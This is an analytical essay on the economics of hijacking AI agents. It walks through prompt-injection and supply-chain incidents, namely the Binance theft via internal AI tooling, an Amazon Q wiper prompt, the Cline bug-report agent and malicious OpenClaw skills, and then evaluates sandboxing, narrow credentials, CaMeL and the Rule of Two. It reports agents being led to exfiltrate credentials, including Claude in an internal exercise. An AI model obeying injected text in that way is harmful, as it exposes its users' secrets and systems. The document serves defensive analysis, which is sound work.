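In its public account, Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques but doesn't identify the tool or explain how they used it. Muncaster reports that they accessed the tool through B's computer and used it to compromise the other two machines. According to Constantin's opening sentence, the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the rest of that article agrees with the narrower version, in which they used the tool to reach two developers' computers and stolen credentials to reach the wallets.

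Several different events would fit this description. The attackers may have posed as Engineer B and asked an agent to do something on colleagues' computers. They may have planted text that the colleagues' own agents later read, which would be prompt injection. Or they may have tampered with software that the tool delivered to employees. In that case it would hardly matter that the tool was AI, since attackers could have done the same with any program that delivers software to employees.

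It is also unclear what permissions the tool had and whether anyone had to approve its actions. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This may mean the tool could reach more than it should have, but after losing $6.3 billion, Binance would probably have rebuilt anything the thieves had touched. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that three outside firms are now reviewing Binance's security, so more details may come out.

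Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says none of the other steps "required a model." He lists a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission.

Segal's company sells a system that looks for suspicious activity during Zoom calls, so he has a reason to talk about fake interviews. But he is right about the other steps, which are all old methods. He is less convincing when he calls this the first large incident in the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx attack had already raised it in August 2025, and involved many more victims and much less money.

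### Whether the thieves needed it

The attackers had already gained control of Engineer B's computer through weeks of deception when they got to the AI tool. So the theft isn't an example of an outsider getting in by writing something for an agent to read.

The tool helped the attackers get from one employee's computer to two others. Intruders have done that for decades with stolen passwords, or by sending a malicious file from a colleague's account. These attackers had got onto Engineer A's computer once before without any AI. Without the tool, they would probably have found another way, though Binance caught them in June and might have caught them again. The tool may therefore have improved their chance of success, but nobody outside the investigation can estimate by how much.

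It probably didn't determine whether Binance was worth attacking. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted, leaving the thieves with at most $3.45 billion. Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. Suppose, crudely, that those were 57 failed attempts and this was the 58th. Even if the thieves can cash out only a tenth of the remaining money, they will have made nearly $6 million per attempt.

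Binance is the kind of target that has always suited the manual attacks Herley describes, because it is obviously valuable and the gain far exceeds any plausible cost of labour, even for many fake interviews. The theft is therefore weak evidence about whether delegation has made it profitable to carry out an attack that gains $100 from an ordinary developer.

### A wiper that didn't run

In July 2025, somebody put destructive instructions into a code editor extension for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant made by AWS. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) describes the instructions as a prompt injection in the style of a wiper, which is malware that destroys data.

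A person claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change to the extension's public source code on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The official release of 17 July included their addition. The person said they wanted to warn users about the product's security, according to *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025).

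AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) is consistent with this account. It explains that a credential in the system that builds the extension had overly broad permissions. The intruder used it to add the malicious code, and the next release included that code automatically. The code failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing on any customer's system. AWS replaced the credential and released a clean version.

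If the code had worked, the assistant would have supplied access to each user's files and perhaps their cloud accounts. But anyone who can add code to an extension can make the extension delete files itself, without relying on a model that might refuse. By Raymond Chen's test, the prompt added little or nothing to what the intruder could already do. It may have been harder for reviewers to spot than ordinary destructive code, or the intruder may have chosen it to make a point about AI.

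No one is known to have lost anything in the attack, though some commentators speculated that a million developers could have been at risk. That estimate is far too high. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that total counts every installation since it first appeared, and the affected version was current for only a few days.

Researchers have demonstrated more worrying attacks on the same product. In October 2025, AWS responded to a series of blog posts called "The Month of AI Bugs" with a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). The posts showed that a malicious file could make the assistant run commands without anyone confirming them, if the user had a chat session open and the assistant deliberately opened the file. The attacker supplied only text and relied on the assistant's access. Although these were only demonstrations, they fit the argument about delegation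 much better than the crime does.

### The bug report that hijacked an agent

The real case closest to the running example involved Cline, a coding agent that programmers download from npm. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to read and answer problem reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands.

According to Cline's post-mortem (2026), a stranger could hijack the agent by writing a report. The developers had limited the agent's permissions on GitHub so that it could reply to reports but not change the code. However, a separate weakness in the build system connected the agent's work to the much more powerful process that published new versions, and an attacker could use that connection to steal the publishing credentials.

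Security researcher Adnan Khan worked this out by testing a copy of the project and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't deal with the report until Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. The page its developers used to check their work showed no active tokens, even though the exposed one still worked.

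On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor stole the token, reportedly by exploiting the flaw in the agent that read reports. If that is right, the thief probably exploited the flaw before Khan disclosed it or in the half-hour afterwards. The agent had been exposed for 50 days.

The unauthorised version also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the rest of the package was unchanged. The version stayed up for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in that time, roughly what one would expect for a package downloaded 90,000 times a week.

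In this case the agent did supply the missing access. Normally a person reads a stranger's problem report, and nothing in it can run on the project's build system. Once Cline's developers used an agent to automate their replies, text in a report could run there. An outsider with a free account could then reach software that thousands of people install.

Conventional automation can fail in the same way. The Nx attackers also stole a publishing token from a public project, by exploiting a flaw in conventional automation. The AI agent gave Cline's attacker another way to exploit a well-known weakness.

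There is no sign that the attacker gained anything. If they had installed malware and made an average of $100 per download, they would have made $400,000 in the eight hours. Instead, the 4,000 downloads installed a free AI agent without starting it. The attack may have been a prank or a warning, or the attacker may have hoped to use the agents later. Nobody has publicly established who the attacker was or what they wanted.

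### Malicious skills for OpenClaw

By then, a larger campaign was targeting OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026 as a personal and professional assistant. Users extend it with "skills", packages that teach it new tasks, and many get them from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

Koi Security checked 2,857 of these skills and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi later raised the number to 824 as the marketplace grew. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks were malicious. By 5 February another security team had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which was responsible for 677.

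These counts cover different dates and collections, and deciding what is malicious takes judgement. *ClawHub Security Signals* is about scanning tools that disagree. But even the lowest figures are alarming. A user who installed ten random skills from Koi's sample would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious one. Most users don't pick at random, which is presumably why the attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings.

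*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that this was easy because an attacker needed only a short file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. The malicious skills delivered infostealers, which collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and the keys that developers use to log in to servers and AI services. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* also reports backdoors and keyloggers, which record what people type.

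Some invented numbers give an idea of the cost. If each of the 1,184 skills took ten minutes to prepare, the campaign took about 200 hours. At $50 an hour, that is roughly $10,000, which the attackers would recover by making $100 from each of 100 victims. One account published 677 skills, probably by automating the work, so the real cost may have been much lower. The attackers' income is unknown because these studies counted skills, not victims.

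### Old tricks in a new shop

*MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that most of the 703 malicious skills its researchers collected from public ClawHub projects are ordinary supply-chain abuse adapted to skills, "not a new class of attack". In 607 of them (86.3%), the skill was presented as doing something harmless but first required the user or the agent to install fake "prerequisite" software.

Criminals have long tricked people into installing fake tools. Binance's Engineer A fell for much the same trick in June, through a search advertisement rather than a skill. When an OpenClaw user reads the instructions and installs the prerequisite by hand, the criminals' only new advantage is a busy marketplace with few checks, because the user, rather than the agent, gave them access.

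*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, emphasizes a different aspect of the campaign. It reports that 91% of malicious skills included prompt injection aimed at the agent, so the attackers were targeting the person and the AI at the same time. Both percentages can be right, because an instruction to install a fake prerequisite is a trick if a person reads it and a prompt injection if an agent does.

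Adding prompt injection makes a skill no harder to write, and the skill then works if either the user or the agent is fooled. Attackers therefore had good reason to include it even if it rarely worked, so the 91% is weak evidence that prompt injection got them in. Neither figure shows whether the user or the agent installed the malware in a typical case.

*MalSkillBench* describes two skills that rewrote the agent's account of its own identity and goals, an attack with no close equivalent in older malware. An ordinary malicious package usually runs when someone installs or loads it, while skills like these can keep influencing the agent from one session to the next. They are rare in the sample, but according to the paper, the sample comes from a few large campaigns and covers only a small part of what attackers could do.

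| Incident | What the AI supplied | Would it have worked without the AI? | Known gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Nothing, because the code failed | Yes, with ordinary destructive code | None |
| OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | A marketplace, and in some cases an agent that installed the malware | Largely, by tricking users | Stolen credentials, of unknown value |
| Cline, February 2026 | A way into the build system, reportedly | Not by this route | None |
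| Binance, October 2026 | A way from one employee's computer to two others | Probably, with more risk of failure | Up to $3.45 billion |

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could conclude from this table that hijacked agents are mostly a distraction. The argument about delegation predicts that outsiders will profit from hijacking agents with text alone, but none of the four attacks is a clear case in which someone is known to have done so. The only attack that made a fortune started on a computer the attackers had already compromised, and the one that apparently started with a stranger's text made no money.

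Older methods still work. Binance's thieves needed malware, a stolen credential and a permission that was too broad. Michael Barnhart of the security company DTEX told Reuters that experts and officials had warned about fake job interviews for years. An attacker who can get an engineer to run a program has little reason to write a message that a model may refuse. Florêncio and Herley would expect this, since an attacker picks whatever pays best, whether or not it is new. No one has reported criminals using CVE-2026-22708, the Cursor flaw that made an old technique useful again.

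Another reason for doubt is that most of the people who count malicious skills work for companies that sell protection against them. After the Cline incident, an executive at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, told The Hacker News that the risk was "no longer theoretical". But Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, a security company that also stands to gain from alarm, judged the overall impact to be low, and Cline's own advisory gave the incident the lowest severity rating.

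The sceptic is right that most of the danger so far has come from stolen credentials and strangers' software. Someone planning a security budget from these four incidents would start with those two, and would be foolish to neglect either in order to defend against prompt injection.

The argument is less convincing as a forecast. It treats the old and new methods as alternatives, but the OpenClaw attackers could put both in one file with no extra effort. The two missing conditions, access from outside and a large gain, have each occurred separately. Cline's attacker could reach thousands of developers' machines but didn't use that access to steal anything, and defenders can't count on the next attacker making the same choice.

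### Why so few cases are visible

All four incidents came to light through something the attackers did in public. They moved billions of dollars on public ledgers, published packages on npm or ClawHub, or edited open-source code. A thief who gets one developer's agent to hand over a token has no reason to publish anything. Whatever the thief does with the token appears under the developer's name, and the developer may never find out.

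If the thief later uses that token to enter a company's systems, investigators may correctly record the intrusion as the use of a stolen credential without learning that an agent gave the credential away. Figures on how intrusions begin can therefore show stolen credentials far ahead of hijacked agents even if some of those credentials came from agents. Anyone who cites such figures against the argument needs to know how far back the investigators traced each theft.

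Public accounts of an attack can easily omit the role of AI. Binance's first notice, on 30 October, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but not the AI tool. Binance mentioned the tool only in a longer report four days later. Most victims lose far less than the $6.3 billion lost in this attack, face fewer questions and never publish a second report, so any role AI played may go unreported.

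People may also keep quiet about attacks. Segal points out that an employee who ran a fake employer's coding test on a company laptop can't report it without admitting they were looking for another job. He has no information that this happened at Binance. A developer who switched off an agent's permission prompts against company policy could have a similar reason not to report an attack.

Under-reporting can't fully explain why the public record contains so few hijackings. If hijacking agents already paid as well as ordinary phishing, many criminals would be doing it, and some would be careless enough to get caught. Victims of extortion would also know they had been attacked, because extortionists have to contact them. Hijackings are probably more common than the public record suggests, but they are probably still an uncommon way to make money.

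Attackers have been quick to find agents. *SoK* notes that researchers identified malicious skills on ClawHub within weeks of its launch, and Cline's agent had been reading reports for less than two months when its credential leaked. Attackers have been slower to benefit from what they find. One intruder's code had a syntax error, another installed harmless software, and in the Nx attack most of the victims' AI tools failed to carry out the malware's instructions. Mistakes like these protected people in 2025 and early 2026, but they are easy to correct, so how long this protection lasts depends partly on how quickly attackers learn.

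## Which defences make these attacks unprofitable again

In the running example, an attempt costs one cent and brings in 20 cents on average. A defence removes the attacker's profit if it cuts either the gain or the chance of success to a twentieth, or makes an attempt cost 20 times as much. Defenders can get the same effect by combining smaller changes, such as cutting the gain from $100 to $20, halving the chance of success and doubling the cost of an attempt.

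| Term | Running example | Attack stops paying at | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success (G) | $100 | $5 | Isolated machines, narrow credentials, network limits |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.002 | 0.0001 | Resistant models, input filters, separating text from actions |
| Per-target cost (c) | $0.01 | $0.20 | Vetting of packages and plugins |
| Number of targets (N) | 10,000 | Fewer than 5,264 | Fast patching, differing setups |

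Reducing the number of targets, N, is weaker than the other changes because every remaining target is still worth attacking. With 5,000 targets, the margins add up to $950, which doesn't cover the example's $1,000 fixed cost. An attacker who had spent only $100 on preparation would still make $850.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Suppose the stranger's bug report persuades the developer's agent to collect credentials and send them away. If the agent runs in a suitable sandbox, the operating system blocks it from opening files outside the project or connecting to an unfamiliar server. These restrictions apply whatever the report says, so the attacker can't get around them with better wording. Lowering G therefore doesn't require the model to judge every text correctly.

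A sandbox needs limits on both file access and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out whatever it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and then use the network. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* adds that the operating system should enforce the limits, because the agent's own checks can no longer monitor a command once it starts another program.

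In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, little marked them as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the attack.

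Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested limits of this kind using a system outside the model that records what the agent has done and checks each new action against the task and the earlier actions. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential documents or to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate step, which assumes that the attacker has already fooled the model and in effect sets p to one.

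On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. Checking actions against the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Neither of these reductions, roughly tenfold and sevenfold, would be enough by itself in the running example, but criminals usually earn more from theft than from destruction.

The limits also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. Somebody has to list the forbidden combinations in advance, and the system doesn't check the details of an action it permits. Muruaga designed and tested the system alone, so an independent test would be valuable.

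### Sandboxes and separate machines

Anthropic isolates its agents in different ways depending on who uses them.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What a hijacked agent could damage | Main cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary space on Anthropic's servers | That session's files | No access to files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | The user's computer, with limits on files and connections | The project folder | Judging requests to go beyond the limits |
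| Claude Cowork, for general office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders the user shares | A slower start and less visibility |

(Connecting an agent to other services extends its reach in each case.)

The Claude Code sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can work freely inside it. This is unusual for a security measure, in that it can make work easier. Running agents in separate virtual machines has caused more trouble. In an early version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any failure there made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user outside. Companies also found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

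Isolation has sometimes failed too. An outside researcher found that data could leave Cowork through a service it was allowed to contact, so Anthropic now also checks whose account each request belongs to. Anthropic also fixed several flaws that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Across its products, the widely used isolation software held up while the parts Anthropic had built itself failed, which is a reason for companies to be wary of designing their own sandbox.

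Even a perfect sandbox contains whatever the agent needs for its job. The developer with the crashing program could give the agent an isolated machine with no credentials and only a copy of the public source code. A thief would find almost nothing there that isn't already on the internet. The remaining danger is a harmful change hidden in the agent's patch, which could reach everyone who installs the program if the developer approves it.

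Defenders can lower the average gain by isolating only the agents of the most valuable victims. In the running example, 20 successes bring in $2,000. If one victim accounts for $1,900 of that and the other 19 for a total of $100, isolating that one victim's agent cuts the average from $100 to about $5. Companies know which employees can publish software or move money, so they can isolate those employees' agents first.

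### Credentials that open less

An agent's credentials determine much of what a hijacker gains. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to issue credentials for a particular task and service, let them expire quickly, and keep longer-lived ones where the agent can't see them. Claude Code's web version keeps the developer's GitHub credentials out of the agent's sandbox. When the agent tries to submit code, a program outside the sandbox checks the request and only then attaches the real credential.

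Against automated theft, limiting what a credential can do matters more than limiting how long it lasts. Tokens that expired after an hour would have stopped the August 2025 Nx attackers from exposing private projects two days after the first thefts, but the malware that hit an Nx contributor in May 2026 used the stolen token within 74 seconds.

OpenAI's guide gives an example similar to the running one. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent can inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it can't merge or deploy the change. The project's rules block unsafe changes. OpenAI concedes that a hijacked agent could still waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm would stop before it reached customers.

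Narrowing an agent's permissions takes work because somebody has to decide what each task needs, and an agent with too little access has to stop and ask. Narrow permissions also help only if there is no other route to broader ones. Cline's developers had restricted what their agent could do on GitHub, but a weakness in the build system still connected it to their publishing credentials.

### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

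Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep the text an agent reads from determining its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pair of models. One sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. The other reads untrusted text but can't use the tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the reading model summarise them, and emails the result to the colleague. An instruction in the notes to email somebody else may fool the reading model, but the program has no step for sending that email. The software running the program also tracks where each piece of data came from, so a company can add rules about where private data may go. *Operationalizing CaMeL*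 (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish emails that follow such rules from emails that break them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, where one agent passes jobs to others. They made 949 attempts per model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
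| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Text that one agent treated as untrusted could reach another as part of its instructions, so protecting each agent separately wasn't quite enough. The extended version keeps untrusted text separate from instructions when agents communicate.

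The 0.2% average in the middle column happens to match the success rate in the running example, at which the attacker makes $900. The zeros in the last column are better, though 4,745 attempts are too few to rule out a profitable attack. CaMeL's design is a stronger reason to trust it, because text that never reaches the planning model can't add steps to the plan.

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. In a separate test, individual CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack on the older, smaller GPT-4o mini but cut its task success by more than half. The loss therefore seems to be shrinking as models get better at planning ahead.

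This defence is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for screens it will never see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to such agents and kept at most 57% of the strongest models' performance. The plans needed about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo. A misleading screen could still influence which of the planned steps the agent took, and the researchers expect defences against this to reduce the risk without guaranteeing security.

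Foerster and colleagues note that this approach works poorly when the untrusted text itself specifies the steps. In the running example, the agent has to follow the bug report to reproduce the crash, so CaMeL suits an assistant that summarises meeting notes much better than it suits the developer's agent.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply without building a new kind of agent. Meta says that until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

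The agent in the running example has all three. It reads a stranger's report, uses the developer's accounts, and can change code and send data. The developer could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | How the agent would work | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only material from trusted people | Automatic fixes for bugs that strangers report |
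| Sensitive access | It works on a copy of the public code, without credentials | Help that requires private files or accounts |
| Changes and outside communication | It prepares a patch in isolation and waits for approval | Unattended work |

Removing the agent's access to anything sensitive seems the least disruptive defence here because the code is already public. A company whose code is secret might prefer to restrict what the agent reads. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that accepts material only from approved authors.

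The rule lowers p if the agent stops reading strangers' text, and lowers G if the agent loses access or can't act alone. Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much either falls in practice. Meta also warns that a user may approve a harmful action without looking, and that some useful agents, such as those working in the background, don't fit the rule well.

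### Resistant models and filters

Training a model to resist injected instructions restricts users less than isolation does, because the agent keeps all its tools. Input filters also let the agent keep its tools, though they can slow it down or remove text it needs. But even at the lowest success rates measured in tests of resistant models, attacks can still be profitable. Anthropic reports that single attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.7 worked about 0.1% of the time. If each success earns $100 and each attempt costs one cent, the attacker brings in an average of ten cents per attempt.

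If only one developer in ten has an agent that both reads the report and has useful access, as in the earlier example, the attack is no longer profitable. It becomes profitable again if the average victim is worth $1,000, or if the victims use a less resistant model.

Simpler measures help less. One is to repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is more likely to follow the user's instructions. *AgentSys* found that 14.69% of attacks on GPT-4o mini still worked with this defence. David C is wary of filters that look for known malicious phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction. He advises caution about any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

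He does recommend keeping detailed records, since failed actions can reveal an attack early. Records help less once a hijacking succeeds, because the agent's actions then look authorised.

### Vetting, patching and variety

When a marketplace removes malicious add-ons quickly, attackers pay more to reach each victim. Suppose, as before, that a malicious skill takes about $8 of labour to prepare. If it reaches 833 people, each victim costs the attacker about one cent. If the marketplace removes it after it has reached 42, each costs about 20 cents, which is enough to eliminate the attacker's profit.

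OpenAI recommends that companies keep an inventory of approved tools and prefer skills they own and have reviewed over uncurated downloads. It also advises holding back new functions until somebody has checked them, because an update may give a read-only tool the ability to make changes. This vetting takes staff time and delays useful tools. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much it raises attackers' costs.

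Vetting software also doesn't check everything the software will fetch. Anthropic notes that an approved tool can still bring a stranger's malicious text to the agent. Vetting does nothing about the bug report, which is as easy to file as before. A project could let its agent read reports only from established contributors, so that an attacker would first have to build a reputation, but honest newcomers would have to wait for a person to read theirs.

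Fast patching leaves attackers with fewer targets, but only if people install the update. Customers were slow to adopt Amazon's redesigned credential service, which wasn't on by default. David C gives the example of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after years of breaches had led to better defaults.

Using a variety of agents should also reduce N, but attacks that work on the most resistant model often work on others. A company that uses several agents also has more products to configure and keep updated, so it might do better to put that effort into isolating a single agent.

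### What six government agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), led by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), says organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published this joint advice on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

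Much of the detailed advice would lower G. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, isolation between agents, and human approval wherever a mistake could do serious harm. The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, not the agent. The agencies also recommend filters for prompt injection and a list of approved tools and versions, and suggest expanding an agent's access in stages as it proves reliable.

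The agencies want organisations to prioritise containing risk and being able to undo mistakes over efficiency. They even suggest that organisations consider dropping a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent. This is sound advice for a power company, but many software companies would have to give up the efficiency they bought agents for. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Its developers were more productive as a result, though Anthropic writes that it would have rejected that level of access a year earlier.

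The document's advice isn't binding. It lists many measures without estimating what they would cost or how much each would reduce the risk, so an organisation that can afford only three has to choose for itself. For the attacks described here, network limits, narrow credentials and isolation look like the best three because they work even when the agent has been fooled.

### Why people leave the defences off

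Asking users for approval is the easiest defence to add, but they soon tire of it. Anthropic noticed this within weeks of releasing Claude Code. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which gets harder when an agent works quickly or several run at once.

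NVIDIA, much like Mindgard, recommends asking for approval again every time an agent wants to cross one of its limits. If the agent needs to do this often, the requests add to the prompts people ignore, so the sandbox has to be set up first and match what the job requires.

Isolation also removes some of what made delegating useful. David C describes a simple proposal that an agent reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. In the running example, the stranger can only file reports on a public website, so the agent could do little else while reading one. The Record reports that the proposal's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

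OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push employees towards agents their company doesn't supervise. If employees connect the same accounts to an agent with no limits, a strict limit on the official agent might raise an attacker's average gain from hijacking.

### Who bears the loss

The developer who chooses broad access gets the benefit of it, but other people may suffer most of the damage. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as many security failures as bad technology. In his comparison of cash machine fraud, American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks spent more on security but became careless and suffered more fraud.

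Suppose a developer has a one in 500 chance each year of a hijacking that costs the developer $1,000 and the program's users $100,000. The average yearly loss is $2 for the developer and $200 for the users. A sandbox that takes $50 worth of the developer's time each year isn't worthwhile for the developer alone, but it is for the developer and users combined. The users can't switch the sandbox on, and most don't know which agent the developer uses.

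Buyers also have trouble judging which agents are safer. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes because such products are rarely documented thoroughly, and without that documentation he finds it hard to know how far to trust them. If customers can't tell how strong a sandbox is, companies have less reason to spend money on a better one.

Procurement advice addresses a small part of this. The six agencies refer organisations buying agents to US guidance on software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components. Such a list can help a buyer find out whether an agent contains a component with a known flaw, but not how much access the agent will have or how often a stranger's text will fool it.

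The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in their own policies. OpenAI says whoever deploys an agent "remains responsible for the outcome", though it accepts that a company running the agent's platform must secure that platform. Liability gives businesses a reason to limit access if somebody can make them pay, as a regulator did after the Capital One breach. But volunteers who maintain free programs usually publish them under licences that disclaim liability, so people who install the programs may have nobody to recover their losses from.
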